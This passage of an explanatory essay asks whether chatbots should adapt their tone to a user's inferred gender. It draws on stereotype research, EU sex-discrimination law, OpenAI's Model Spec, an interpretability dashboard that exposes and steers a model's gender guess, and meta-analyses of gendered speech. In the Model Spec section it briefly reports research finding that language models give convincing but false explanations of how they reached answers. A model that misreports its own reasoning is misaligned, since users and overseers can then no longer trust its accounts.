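where μ is the average accuracy across the sets and σ is the standard deviation. With only three sets and accuracies of 90%, 90% and 30%, μ would be 70% and σ about 28.3%, which gives a score of 0.71. But a model that is right 20% of the time for every set scores a perfect 1, because σ is then zero. The score measures how evenly a model treats the sets, so developers also need to look at the accuracies.

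### Teaching people the stereotype

The feedback argument is that a model learns a gendered style from existing text and uses it with millions of people. Those people come to expect women and men to talk that way, or start to talk that way themselves, and what they write becomes training data for later models.

The best-known version of this argument comes from UNESCO's 2019 report on voice assistants, *I'd Blush If I Could*, named after a reply that Siri's default female voice gave to insults. According to UN News' *Are robots sexist?*, the report attributed submissive female assistants to a shortage of women in the teams that built them, when women made up 12% of AI researchers. UNESCO recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default and program them to discourage gender-based insults. Its director of gender equality, Saniye Gülser Corat, said that the assistants' subservience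 affects how people speak to female voices and "models how women respond to requests".

The report also relies on the scholar Safiya Noble. She calls the commands people give to assistants "powerful socialization tools", as quoted in TechRadar's *Alexa, Siri, and Google Assistant promote sexist attitudes towards women, says UN*, and thinks they teach children in particular that women should respond on demand. Another passage, quoted by the NZ Herald, predicts that people will penalise real women for not behaving like assistants. These are expert judgements, and testing them would require measuring how people treat women before and after using an assistant.

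The evidence is better for some steps than for others. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (Ross, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) supports the copying step. In the study, a diverse group of listeners described AI voices from a popular commercial platform. They used sexualised and submissive words more often for the female voices, and associated the male voices more with dominance and positive traits. Ross and colleagues conclude that the voices express a narrow, largely binary range of gender.

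There is also good evidence that people stereotype gendered machines. The psychologists Ashley Martin and Malia Mason ran five studies, with 10,781 reviews and participants in total, for *Hey Siri I Love You*. In one, people judged a new car that the researchers presented as female, male or neither (Staloch, 2022, *New psychology research finds people feel more attached to gendered technology*). Giving a machine a gender made people stereotype it more, but also made them more attached to it. Martin and Mason think that companies get most of the benefit from this attachment, while society at large shares the harm from the stereotypes. Martin told Reese (2023) that gendered technology probably reinforces stereotypes. But stereotyping a female car doesn't necessarily change how a person thinks of women.

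A written label may have less effect than a voice. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), 1,157 people judged a text-based AI manager that was female, male or of no stated gender. Its gender had no significant effect on how fair, trustworthy or competent they thought it was. Their ratings depended mostly on whether it had picked them as the best player. But *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) cites research in which people were more likely to exploit AI agents labelled female than humans with the same label.

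The next claim, that people who give orders to a female assistant will talk less respectfully to women, has the least evidence. A research proposal, *Exploring Gender Biases in Language Patterns of Human-Conversational Agent Conversations* (2024), calls it an "assumption" and plans to test it by having some people use a female personal assistant and others a female technical expert, then measuring changes in their attitudes and behaviour.

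*The Digital Mirror* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the balance of women and men in image search results affected people's beliefs about the balance in the real world. Speech could work similarly, but believing that few women are engineers is different from believing that women hedge. People also don't seem especially suspicious of AI on this subject. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) told some Spanish speakers that part of the material they were judging was AI-generated. This made no difference to how much they agreed with biased statements about gender. The experiment did not test whether reading the statements changed anyone's beliefs.

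Blevins found that users adjust their function words to ChatGPT's about as much as people do to one another's. This is a small shift within a conversation, and the feedback argument works only if the shift lasts beyond the chat and extends to gendered habits. The final step, from changed speech to the next model's training data, is still conjecture.

If chatbots do teach people how women and men talk, designers could also use them to teach something else. *Adhering Steering and Queering Treatment of Gender in Natural Language Generation* (2020) describes three approaches, with chatbots as one example. Developers can remove gender attributes, steer gender differences away from the norm, or "queer" gender by producing text that unsettles stereotypes. Under the second approach, a designer could make Emma blunt and give a male character the "aww" and the pet names. This is an argument against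 banning gendered characters, but it depends on the same unproven influence on users as the original argument. An unproven harm can still be a good reason to drop a stereotyped default that nobody asked for, since little would be lost, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse a user who asks for a gentle, chatty Emma.

### An accurate average can still be unfair

If women do prefer warmer replies on average, a chatbot that gave every woman a warm reply would please more women than it annoyed. According to the argument from fairness, this would still be the wrong way to treat a woman who has said nothing about what she likes.

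In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) found that models giving career advice told otherwise identical women and men to negotiate for different things. They argue that even if the models were only predicting what women and men tend to want, applying a group average to someone who has revealed no preference is statistical discrimination, whether or not the average is accurate. They add that circumstances help to produce these preferences, citing research in which the gap between women's and men's stated preferences for family-friendly terms narrowed when the long-term cost in pay was made obvious to them.

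European law has dealt with the same problem in insurance. Directive 2004/113/EC requires equal treatment of women and men in access to goods and services. It covers private companies and public bodies that offer these to the public, outside private and family life, but not employment, education, or the content of media and advertising. For new contracts, Article 5(1) barred insurers from using sex in a way that made individuals' premiums or benefits differ. Article 5(2) let member states allow proportionate differences where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk.

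Belgium used this exemption for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged it. On 1 March 2011, in Case C-236/09, the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012. After that date, insurers could no longer charge new customers different prices by sex, even though women live longer than men on average and young women have fewer serious car accidents than young men. This applied even where women had paid less.

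The Court's reasoning was narrower than the moral argument. It held that the directive aimed at equal premiums and benefits for women and men, and that an exemption with no end date worked against that aim and was incompatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court, made the broader argument. She wrote that life expectancy also depends on factors such as work, diet and smoking, and that insurers used sex as a stand-in for them because it was convenient. She did not think convenience justified this, and pointed out that insurers could not use race in the same way.

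No court is known to have applied either the ruling or the directive to a chatbot. A chatbot that a company offers to the public could well count as a service. But a woman claiming direct discrimination would have to show that the chatbot treated her less favourably than it treats, or would treat, a man in a comparable situation. A reply that begins with "aww" is not obviously worse than a brisk one. Her case would be stronger if the "aww" reply also left out an example or step that a man received.

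The best reply to the fairness argument is that less is at stake in tone than in insurance pricing. People use averages all the time to choose how to speak to strangers, and usually nobody minds. A higher premium can cost hundreds of euros, whereas a user can correct the wrong tone in one message if she notices it and knows she can change it. A gendered tone is therefore a much smaller wrong than a gendered price. But it is also harder to excuse, because a chatbot can ask a user how she likes its replies, or adapt to her as she writes, while an insurer can't find out how long a particular customer will live.

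### Does this rule out gendered characters in fiction?

The arguments from misgendering and fairness are about real people who have not said who they are or what they want. They don't apply to a novelist who writes a woman who sounds feminine, or to a chatbot that plays one in an interactive story. A novelist decides a character's gender, so can't misgender her, and doesn't need to guess the reader's gender to write her dialogue.

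The category argument also leaves writers free to portray gender in dialogue. If people do gender partly through talk, a writer can show a character doing it differently at work and at home. The only mistake would be to assume that being a woman determines how she talks, and that would be mainly a literary fault.

The feedback argument does apply to fiction, and critics have long complained that novels and films teach stereotypes, but they have generally asked for better and more varied characters, not a ban on female ones. UNESCO's recommendation was similarly limited, since it objected to making assistants female by default. A novel's readers also meet many other heroines, whereas a company that gives every customer the same submissive female voice has far more influence over what people hear. Most of those customers only wanted help with a simple task, such as setting a timer.

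## The case for adapting to the person instead

The third position is that a chatbot should ignore a user's gender and adapt its style to what the person asks for and how they write. If Daniel says that he is dreading his interview and could use some encouragement, he gets the reply that begins with "Aww". If Emma types "interview tmrw, what do i do tonight", she gets the two short sentences. Supporters can accept that women and men differ on average. But they argue that a person's own words are a much better guide to that person than the average is, and some simple arithmetic supports this.

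### What a few messages are worth

In the earlier example of tentative language, where *d* was 0.23, women averaged 2.3 more expressions an hour than men, with a standard deviation of 10. To see how much of the variation between individuals comes from gender, statisticians use the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. With equal numbers of women and men, each group's average is 1.15 away from the overall one. Gender therefore adds 1.15², or about 1.3, to the variance, while differences among people of the same gender add 10², or 100. Gender's share is 1.3 / 101.3, or about 1.3%. For any effect size, the share is

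*d*² / (*d*² + 4).

The other 98.7% is variation among women and among men, which a gender label can't capture.

A single message is also a poor guide to someone's habits, because topic and mood affect it. Its reliability, written ρ, is the share of the variation between different people's messages that comes from their stable habits. Suppose ρ is 0.10, so that 90% of the variation comes from the occasion. That figure is an assumption, not a measurement. Averaging several messages cancels out some of the noise, and the average of *n* messages explains

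*n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

of the variation in people's habits. For five messages this is 0.5 / 1.4, or about 36%.

The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of messages over gender, because the 1.3% is a share of the variation in one hour's counts, and an hour of talk is a noisy measure of habit. If only half the variation in those counts came from stable habits, gender would explain about 2.6% of the variation in the habits, which is still far below 36%. The assumed reliability of 0.10 also matters little, since even with a reliability of 0.01, two messages would explain about 2%. A more serious problem is that the formula treats each message as an independent sample. Five messages sent in ten minutes about the same broken boiler share a topic and a mood, so they reveal less about a person's habits than five messages sent on different days.

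A designer could also use both kinds of evidence. The table shows how much of the variation in a habit the best combination of the two could explain when ρ is 0.10. The last column is for a hypothetical habit on which women and men differ as much as they do in height.

| Messages seen | Messages alone | With a gender label, *d* = 0.23 | With a gender label, *d* = 1.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.3% | 39.9% |
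| 1 | 10.0% | 11.1% | 43.7% |
| 5 | 35.7% | 36.3% | 54.9% |
| 20 | 69.0% | 69.1% | 74.3% |

Before the first message, the gender label is only slightly better than no information. It adds about half a percentage point after five messages and about a tenth of a point after twenty. If the gender difference in style were as large as the one in height, the label alone would be as informative as about six messages and would still help noticeably after twenty. A designer would then have a statistical reason to use it.

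However, people don't always want replies that resemble their own messages. Someone who types curtly on a phone may still want a full and kind answer, and the obvious remedy is to ask people what they want. A gender label doesn't solve this problem, and *Mind the Style* found no significant evidence that gender changed how people responded to a friendly or a direct chatbot.

### Settings, memory and mirroring

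Most of the big assistants already let users set a style. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) describes standing instructions, which a user writes once and the assistant applies to every chat, such as "I write about wine, keep it plain, no dashes." In September 2026, ChatGPT allowed 1,500 characters for these instructions on its free plan and 5,000 on paid plans, and Claude, Gemini and Grok had the same feature. A Polish user could also use them to choose which gendered verb forms the assistant uses for her.

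Settings only help people who know what they want and bother to write it down. An instruction may also suit only some chats, since someone who wants terse answers about spreadsheets may want gentler ones after a bereavement. Projects, which Vonk describes as folders with their own instructions and files, partly solve this because each can have its own style.

Memory takes less effort. All the assistants just named can remember things from earlier conversations, though Gemini's memory depends on the account and its settings. But an assistant may treat a single request as a lasting preference. If Emma once asks for a brutal critique of a cover letter, she may not want brutal replies in later conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that under OpenAI's current Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, a model shouldn't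 store a request made in one setting as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. The model should also distinguish between what the user said and what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank.

Mirroring lets users set a chatbot's tone without describing it, because the chatbot picks up the tone of their messages. The default in the previous edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was to sound like a colleague rather than a close friend. A plain "Hello" called for an offer of help, while "yooooooooo" called for "Yo! What's up?" Blevins found that ChatGPT already matches its users' wording more than people match each other's, so designers may need to restrain mirroring more than encourage it.

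### Showing users what the model assumes

A model can still infer a user's gender without a gender label. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such inferences inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-source chatbot, and built an interface called TalkTuner that displays them.

No suitable collection of conversations from users of known gender existed, so the researchers had language models write 2,400 of them, playing both the chatbot and a female or male user. After the user's last message in each conversation, they added the words "I think the gender of this user is" and recorded the model's internal activations, the thousands of numbers it computes while processing text. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict the user's gender. Its best accuracy on conversations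 held back from training was 94%. Accuracy may be lower for real users, because the prompt told the models to make each conversation reflect the user's gender, which encourages exaggerated differences.

A probe could in principle detect information that the model never uses. To test this, Chen, Wu and colleagues changed the activations while the model was answering. If *x* is the model's internal state and *v* is the direction that a second set of probes associated with a particular gender, they replaced *x* with

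*x* + *Nv*,

where *N* sets the strength of the push. They asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on gender, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and pushed the model towards "female" for one answer and "male" for the other. GPT-4 could tell which answer was which for 93% of the questions. The model's internal estimate of gender therefore does affect its replies, at least when someone pushes it hard and the question invites a difference.

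TalkTuner shows this estimate beside the chat, with a confidence percentage for each of the model's current guesses about the user's age, gender, education and social class. A user whom the model classifies as female can click an arrow to fix the estimate at "male", and the chatbot rewrites its answer. Changing an estimate can alter the content of an answer as well as its tone. When asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights. With the user's estimated social class set to low, it wrote that there were no direct flights.

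Nineteen people tried the prototype, most of them students or researchers with a background in science or technology. They appreciated seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and feel more in control. A group this small and specialized can't show how the general public would react. The dashboard also has no non-binary setting, though a user can set both "female" and "male" to zero. Chen, Wu and colleagues removed the category because the generated conversations confused being non-binary with sexual orientation.

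*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) considers a wider range of guesses, studying how people react to personal information that a model infers from their own past conversations and how much control they want over it. A dashboard of the guesses used to choose a style could leave out gender and show entries such as "prefers short replies". Users would find these easier to check, and could see directly from each one what the chatbot was going to do.

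### What OpenAI tells its models about assumptions

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives several examples of models assuming too much. When a user asks what questions to put to their nurse, a reply beginning "You should ask her" breaks the rule against unnecessary assumptions. When a user in traditional dress asks over video for dinner recipes, it is "presumptuous" to suggest dishes from the culture the clothes seem to indicate. In a voice example, a user has the assistant speak like an old lady and then asks it to rephrase a question more intelligently. The assistant should change the wording but keep the voice, and OpenAI marks a switch to a male voice as a violation.

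None of these examples directly covers a chatbot that guesses a user's gender and becomes warmer, since the nurse is a third party, the recipe example is about culture, and the voice belongs to the assistant. But the reasoning carries over easily. OpenAI allows guesses based on something the user has said. If a model remembers that someone supports the San Francisco Giants, it can assume that a question about "the giants" means that team. Without such a memory, it should ask which team the user means or cover the possibilities. A model that wrote "Zrobiłaś" to a Polish user who had previously described herself as a woman would also be relying on something the user had said, unlike a model that inferred her gender from her exclamation marks.

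The 29 October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company presents in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, drops much of the detailed guidance on style. KIberblick reports that style should instead depend more on users' preferences. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how memories and past conversations should inform a model's idea of what someone wants. A model should not use context merely because it is available. It should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, and gender will often be both.

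Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. He also reports that models should, where possible, work context into a reply silently or naturally. These aims can conflict. Opening every reply with "Since you seem to like encouragement" would be tiresome, but a user can't correct an assumption she can't see. OpenAI's answer is that users can ask how a model used their context and should get a full and accurate explanation. That may be optimistic. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Chen, Wu and colleagues cite research in which language models gave convincing but false accounts of how they reached their answers, so a written list of saved preferences is easier to trust than a model's account of itself.

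### When style stands in for gender

Critics can object that a chatbot adapting to individual style still adapts to gender indirectly. If women hedge slightly more than men, and the chatbot gives gentler replies to people who hedge, women will get gentler replies on average.

In the earlier example, suppose a chatbot knows everyone's habits perfectly and gives the gentle style to anyone who uses more than 21.15 tentative expressions an hour, the midpoint between the two averages. About 55% of women and 45% of men would get it. If the chatbot went by gender instead, all women and no men would. Adapting to the person cuts the gap from 100 percentage points to about nine. It also treats a blunt woman and a blunt man alike, which answers the complaint that people are judged by a group average that doesn't fit them.

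The calculation covers only one habit, though, and a language model responds to many at once. Hedges, exclamation marks, "we" and a mention of a husband are each weak evidence, but together they may be enough for the model to infer the user's gender and answer accordingly. The TalkTuner experiments are evidence that this can happen. In an example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user writes "girlllllll GUESS WHAT" and then announces a place at law school, and the approved reply begins "Yessss congrats!" The reply alone doesn't show whether it is a response to the user's excitement, which is the reason OpenAI gives, or to "girlllllll", a word that many people associate with women.

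Designers can test whether a system is responding to a user's wording or to their inferred gender. They can keep the wording the same and change only the name, or use probes to hold the model's internal estimate of gender constant while the wording changes. They can also limit adaptation to a few named features, such as length, warmth and formality, and leave the substance alone. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec included a similar rule in its section on flattery, under which the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrased it. A hesitant question about a pay rise could then get a gentler answer than a blunt one, but with the same salary figure.

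A system that adapts to each person would probably still use a warmer style with women than with men on average. Supporters of this position can accept that gap if each user who gets the warmer style asked for it or wrote that way, since a man who did the same would get it too. That defence is weaker if people learned their writing style under pressure.

### When mirroring keeps a habit in place

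Lakoff thought girls learn to talk in ways that later stop people from taking them seriously. If she was right, a chatbot that copies a woman's style may help keep her at a disadvantage. Suppose a woman writes, "Sorry, this is probably silly, but could you maybe help me ask my manager for a raise?" A chatbot that mirrors her might draft an email that begins, "Sorry to bother you, I was just wondering if we could maybe talk about my salary."

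A chatbot can avoid much of the problem by treating its reply to her and the email to her manager as separate pieces of writing. The reply can be as gentle as she likes, while the email should suit the manager and the purpose. The current Model Spec makes a similar distinction for privacy, where a draft to colleagues must not reveal a pregnancy the user mentioned in an earlier chat. A designer could apply the same principle to tone.

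The chatbot could also offer a firmer draft beside the tentative one and explain the difference. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants its models to help users reflect, for instance before they send an angry email, but to leave the decision to them. Tentative wording can be tactful, so a chatbot that always recommended the firmer version would treat one style as correct. The chatbot should offer the choice to anyone whose draft is full of apologies, because offering it only to people it took for women would mean adapting to gender again.

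Stored preferences can cause a slower kind of lock-in. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work. His field then moved towards preprints and reports from AI companies, and for months the tool left out much of the best material. He saw no error message, because the only symptom of such a rule is missing material. A note such as "prefers gentle feedback" could work in the same way, since someone who never receives hard criticism has no easy way to notice that it is missing. Designers can reduce the risk by dating each saved preference, giving more weight to recent messages, and occasionally showing users the list so they can delete what no longer fits.

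## How large the differences are, and when they vanish or reverse

The calculation that favoured adapting to the person was based on one measured difference, the *d* of 0.23 for tentative language. A gender label would be more useful if women and men differed more in other habits, or if the difference grew in the situations where people use chatbots. Psychologists have studied both questions with meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into an average effect size. The averages are small for every broad habit they have measured, but the results of single studies vary far more. In research on how much people talk, they range from a *d* of 2.14 with men talking more to a *d* of 2.04 with women talking more. Leaper and Ayres therefore think it is more informative to ask when the differences occur than how large they are on average.

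### The averages

Leaper and Ayres collected studies published between 1968 and 2004 that measured adults' speech by observing it, excluding those that relied on self-reports. Men talked slightly more than women (*d* = 0.14, from 70 samples with 4,385 people), although Leaper and Ayres had predicted the opposite. Women used slightly more affiliative speech (*d* = 0.12, from 54 samples with 2,781 people), and men used slightly more assertive speech (*d* = 0.09, from 50 samples with 2,541 people). All three averages fall below 0.2, Cohen's threshold for a small effect. At *d* = 0.14, a randomly chosen man would talk more than a randomly chosen woman about 54% of the time.

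Two of these averages depend heavily on which studies are included. When Leaper and Ayres removed the most extreme 20% of samples, the difference in affiliative speech fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference in amount of talk remained after that check, but it was 0.36 in journals of the American Psychological Association and only 0.08 elsewhere. Leaper and Ayres suspect that leading journals may have preferred striking results.

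Leaper and Robnett found a larger average difference for tentative language, 0.23, by combining 39 samples from 29 studies with 3,502 people in all. The figure fell to 0.15 without the most extreme 10% of samples, so the calculations in the previous section may have overstated how informative the gender label is. Intensifiers such as "so" showed the largest difference (0.38) and hedges the smallest (0.15), but chance could explain the variation between forms.

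*Meta-Analyses of Gender Effects on Conversational Interruption* (Anderson and Leaper, 1998) combined 43 published studies and found that men interrupted slightly more than women (*d* = 0.15). The difference was 0.33 in studies that looked specifically at intrusive interruptions, which take the floor from the speaker. The father's interruption to correct a flight time would count towards the first figure but probably not the second.

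Counts also don't measure the tone of an interruption. *Heard or Halted?* (2025) covers ten years of oral arguments at the US Supreme Court, where judges often interrupt lawyers. The lawyers usually continued the same argument afterwards. But the language around interruptions of women was slightly more negative than around interruptions of men, even after the researchers allowed for the lawyer's experience, ideology and case type.

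The size and direction of the gender difference also vary within broad categories such as "assertive speech". Men made more suggestions than women (0.27) and scored higher on general measures of task-oriented talk (0.38), but they gave no more orders (0.00), and women criticised slightly more than men (0.13). In affiliative speech, women asked more questions and made more remarks showing they had understood (0.41, from only three tests). They also offered somewhat more support, such as praise (0.16). Men and women differed very little in agreement (0.08) and not at all in small acknowledgments such as "mm".

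Women therefore used more friendly talk than men mainly when it also contributed actively to the conversation, and hardly more when it simply went along with the other person. These recordings provide little support for making a chatbot issue commands when it plays a man or agree with everything when it plays a woman.

### Words in a day

In a 2007 study, Mehl and colleagues recorded 396 college students and estimated that women spoke 16,215 words a day and men 15,669, a much smaller difference than many people believe. They were testing a widely circulated claim from *The Female Brain*, in which the neuropsychiatrist Louann Brizendine wrote, without data, that a woman uses about 20,000 words a day and a man about 7,000.

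Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025), in *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?*, repeated the measurement with 2,197 new people aged 10 to 94. Each person wore a small recorder that switched on at intervals, typically for 30 seconds every 12 minutes, without showing when. Transcribers counted the wearer's own words. Someone who spoke 3,200 words in 400 half-minute clips averaged 8 words a clip, or 960 an hour, which makes 16,320 words in a 17-hour waking day. The recorders captured less than three hours of sound per person on average, so each daily total is a rough estimate.

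Women averaged 13,349 words a day and men 11,950. Individuals varied enormously, from 62 words to 124,134, and both of those people were men.

The 22 samples included groups as different as students in St. Louis, new fathers in Atlanta and older adults in Austin. To keep differences between samples from distorting the result, Tidwell and colleagues compared women with men in the same sample. Women spoke 1,073 more words than men (*d* = 0.13), with a 95% interval from 316 to 1,824. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference under 1,000 words would be too small to matter in practice. Because the interval includes values above and below 1,000, they called the result inconclusive. The interval does rule out that men spoke more overall in the situations recorded.

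| Age | Men's average | Women's average | Estimated difference within samples | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | 8,635 | 9,198 | 513 | −1,206 to 2,286 |
| 18–24 | 11,712 | 12,465 | 841 | −369 to 2,028 |
| 25–64 | 15,641 | 17,710 | 3,275 | 1,492 to 5,074 |
| 65 and over | 9,709 | 9,201 | −788 | −2,013 to 417 |

Only the difference at ages 25 to 64 is clearly large enough to matter by their rule. It corresponds to a *d* of 0.32, so a randomly chosen woman of that age would speak more than a randomly chosen man of that age about 59% of the time. The estimated difference of 3,275 words is larger than the 2,069-word difference between women's and men's plain averages because, at these ages, samples with more men tended to have higher word counts for everyone, so pooling the samples hides part of the difference. Tidwell and colleagues tried to compare the age groups directly in a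 statistical model but could not get it to work, so the contrast between ages is less certain than the difference between women and men aged 25 to 64.

Among 1,227 participants, self-rated talkativeness correlated only weakly with recorded word counts (0.22). Women aged 18 to 24 rated themselves as considerably more talkative than men of that age rated themselves (*d* = 0.38), although the recorded difference was 0.11. Tidwell and colleagues had wondered whether the stereotype would inflate women's self-ratings, but found no consistent pattern across ages. Even so, a designer who asks women and men how they talk could get an answer quite different from a recording.

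### How men and women can both talk more

It seems contradictory that men talked more in Leaper and Ayres's 2007 meta-analysis and women talked more in daily life. The meta-analysis used only observed speech. Tidwell and colleagues mistakenly explain the difference by saying that its studies relied mostly on formal tests of language ability. The sentence they quote from Leaper and Ayres describes an older review by Hyde and Linn.

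A better explanation is that the researchers counted different things. The average of 0.14 combines several measures of talkativeness. Men spoke for more time than women (0.24) and had longer turns or utterances (0.37), but the total number of words was practically equal (0.01). Tidwell and colleagues counted words, so it is fairest to compare their small difference in favour of women with this near-zero difference.

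The two kinds of study also differ because a laboratory session fixes how long people spend in conversation, while the recorders covered the whole day, including how often people had someone to talk to. Suppose a man speaks 5,000 words in each hour of conversation and a woman speaks 4,000. He will talk more in any session they share. But if he spends two hours a day in conversation and she spends three, she will speak 12,000 words a day and he will speak 10,000.

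The difference also depends on the setting. Of the 70 samples in the meta-analysis, 58 came from university laboratories, where men talked more by 0.17. In the 11 samples from elsewhere, the difference was only 0.03. The recorder data were biased the other way, because ethical and legal limits on recording at work meant that they covered mostly leisure and family conversations and missed many of the meetings in which men may talk more. Tidwell and colleagues cite Onnela and colleagues (2014), who measured speech at work with wearable badges. Women talked more in collaborative settings and men in non-collaborative ones, with no difference overall.

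The two results are compatible because men may speak for longer in a discussion between strangers, while women of working age speak more words over a day that includes children, relatives and friends.

### Strangers, company and task

Leaper and Ayres tested 17 moderators (circumstances that change the size or direction of a difference), and Leaper and Robnett tested 11. The table shows three moderators tested in both papers. Positive numbers mean that women scored higher and negative numbers mean that men did, so some signs differ from the original papers.

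| | Amount of talk | Affiliative speech | Assertive speech | Tentative language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | −0.14 | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| Strangers | −0.17 | 0.18 | −0.22 | 0.23 |
| People who know each other well | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Same-gender groups | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.29 | 0.37 |
| Mixed-gender groups | −0.28 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| University laboratory | −0.17 | 0.12 | −0.10 | 0.28 |
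| Elsewhere | −0.03 | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Three of the four differences nearly vanish among people who know each other well. Leaper and Ayres think strangers rely on gender to guide their behavior because they know little else about each other. Married and cohabiting couples are a partial exception. Men talked more than their partners, with an effect size of 0.38, but this comes from only four samples with 92 people.

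The gender of the other speakers has a less uniform effect. Men's lead in amount of talk was larger in mixed groups than in same-gender ones, but the differences in affiliative and assertive speech almost disappeared when women and men talked to each other. In the Weibo replies that Chen and colleagues studied, women and men also became more alike when they answered each other. The proportion of women in a group can matter too. In *The Silent Sex* (2014), which Tidwell and colleagues cite, Karpowitz and Mendelberg found that women's share of the talk was highest in groups that decided by majority rule and had a large majority of women.

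The task affected the size of the differences most. When researchers assigned an impersonal topic, such as a story in the news, men talked far more than women (*d* = 0.79, from seven samples). When people could discuss whatever they liked, men's lead shrank to 0.07. With children present, the difference reversed. Women talked more than men by 0.43, based on only two samples, and used more assertive speech by 0.28, based on six. When Leaper and Ayres tested several moderators at once, the task was the only one that helped to predict all three differences, though for assertive speech it fell just short of statistical significance. Together, the moderators explained roughly a quarter of the variation between samples.

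The difference in tentative language was larger in conversations of more than ten minutes (0.37) than in shorter ones (0.19). Women used more affiliative speech than men by 0.21 in the shortest observations, 0.01 at 10 to 15 minutes, and 0.18 at 20 minutes or more. Leaper and Ayres suggest that people try to make a gender-appropriate impression at first and settle into long-standing habits later. That is possible, but with 17 moderators and three speech habits to test, some patterns will appear by chance, and this could easily be one of them.

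The bottom row of the table also calls for caution, because its figures for affiliative and assertive speech outside the laboratory each come from four samples with about 60 people in total. In the research on tentative language, every sample of undergraduates was in a laboratory and three-quarters of the other samples were not, so nobody can tell whether the difference is larger because the speakers were students or because they were in a laboratory. For intrusive interruptions, by contrast, Anderson and Leaper found larger differences in natural settings than in laboratories, and larger ones in groups of three or more than in pairs.

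### When the topic or the partner changes the style

The clearest reversal comes from an experiment by the communication researcher Nicholas Palomares (2009), described in UC Davis' *Communication prof debunks a stereotype*. He asked nearly 300 students to write emails on topics such as how to change a flat tyre or buy makeup, and told them the recipient's name and gender. He then counted the hedges, disclaimers and tag questions.

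Women wrote more tentatively than men on masculine topics, especially when they thought a man would read the email. One woman wrote that "they" probably start by raising the whole car, "or maybe just the one tire with a tire jack?" Men wrote more tentatively than women on feminine topics, especially to women. One man ended his remarks on cosmetics shops with "I don't know." On neutral topics, such as recommending a restaurant, women and men did not differ.

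The men probably hedged partly because they knew less about makeup. But a man knows the same amount about makeup whoever reads his email, so ignorance alone can't explain why he hedged more to a woman. He may have expected her to know more than he did. Palomares proposes that some topics make people think of themselves as women or men, and that they become tentative when the topic is associated with the other gender. Both explanations predict that the same person will hedge in one email and not in the next, which a fixed "female" style could not reproduce.

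The other person's style also matters. In *Where Is the Gender in Gendered Language?* (2001), Thomson, Murachver and Green had students exchange emails with "netpals" who wrote in a style more typical of either women or men. Both women and men shifted towards their netpal's style. The remaining differences in the students' writing depended more on whom they were writing to than on their own gender.

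What people believe about their partner can also influence a conversation. *Perceived gender and political persuasion* reports an experiment during the 2020 US Democratic primary in which people discussed politics by text, and the researchers told some of them the wrong gender for their partner. The partners did not know they had been mislabelled, so any change in how they wrote had to be a reaction to how the other person wrote to them. The researchers were studying who persuades whom, and concluded that the inequality in influence came from people's expectations and their gendered behaviour together, not from either alone. *Time is On My Side* (2025), which analyses how people share talking time in recorded video chats, raises the same problem for observational data, where a difference between women and men may come from the speakers themselves or from how their partners perceive them.

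### Evidence from written language

The meta-analyses cover speech, while most people type to chatbots, but larger collections of text give a roughly similar picture. In *Gender Differences in Language Use*, Newman and colleagues (2008) analysed more than 14,000 text samples from 70 studies. Women used more words about people and mental states, and men referred more to objects and impersonal topics. The differences tended to be larger when the task let people write what they liked. Leaper and Robnett expected the same pattern for tentative speech, but the difference they found was larger in structured activities (0.25) than in unstructured ones (0.09), though not significantly so.

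In *Women Are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men*, Park and colleagues (2016) studied ten million Facebook messages from more than 52,000 users. Most of the language differed little by gender. Women wrote more about friends and family and in a warmer tone, while men swore and argued more and wrote more about objects. The main disagreement with the spoken studies is about assertiveness. Women's language was slightly more assertive than men's on Facebook but slightly less assertive in the recordings. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the studies defined assertiveness differently and posting to friends is a different situation from debating strangers in a laboratory.

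Both collections mix differences in style with differences in subject. A woman who writes about her sister uses more words that refer to people, even if she would describe a motorbike exactly as a man would. The differences might be smaller where everyone has a similar purpose. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* (2024) examines messages that children and young people sent to counsellors, counting categories such as first-person pronouns, negations and emotion words. Gender differences were statistically significant but accounted for about 1% of the variation, which for a single measure would correspond to a *d* of about 0.2.

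### Three explanations

According to the socialisation explanation, girls and boys learn different ways of talking because they spend much of childhood in separate groups. Girls more often play cooperatively in pairs and learn to keep friends close, while boys more often compete in groups and learn to defend their position. They carry these habits into adulthood. If this explanation is right, the differences should be largest in same-gender groups, where everyone shares the same norms.

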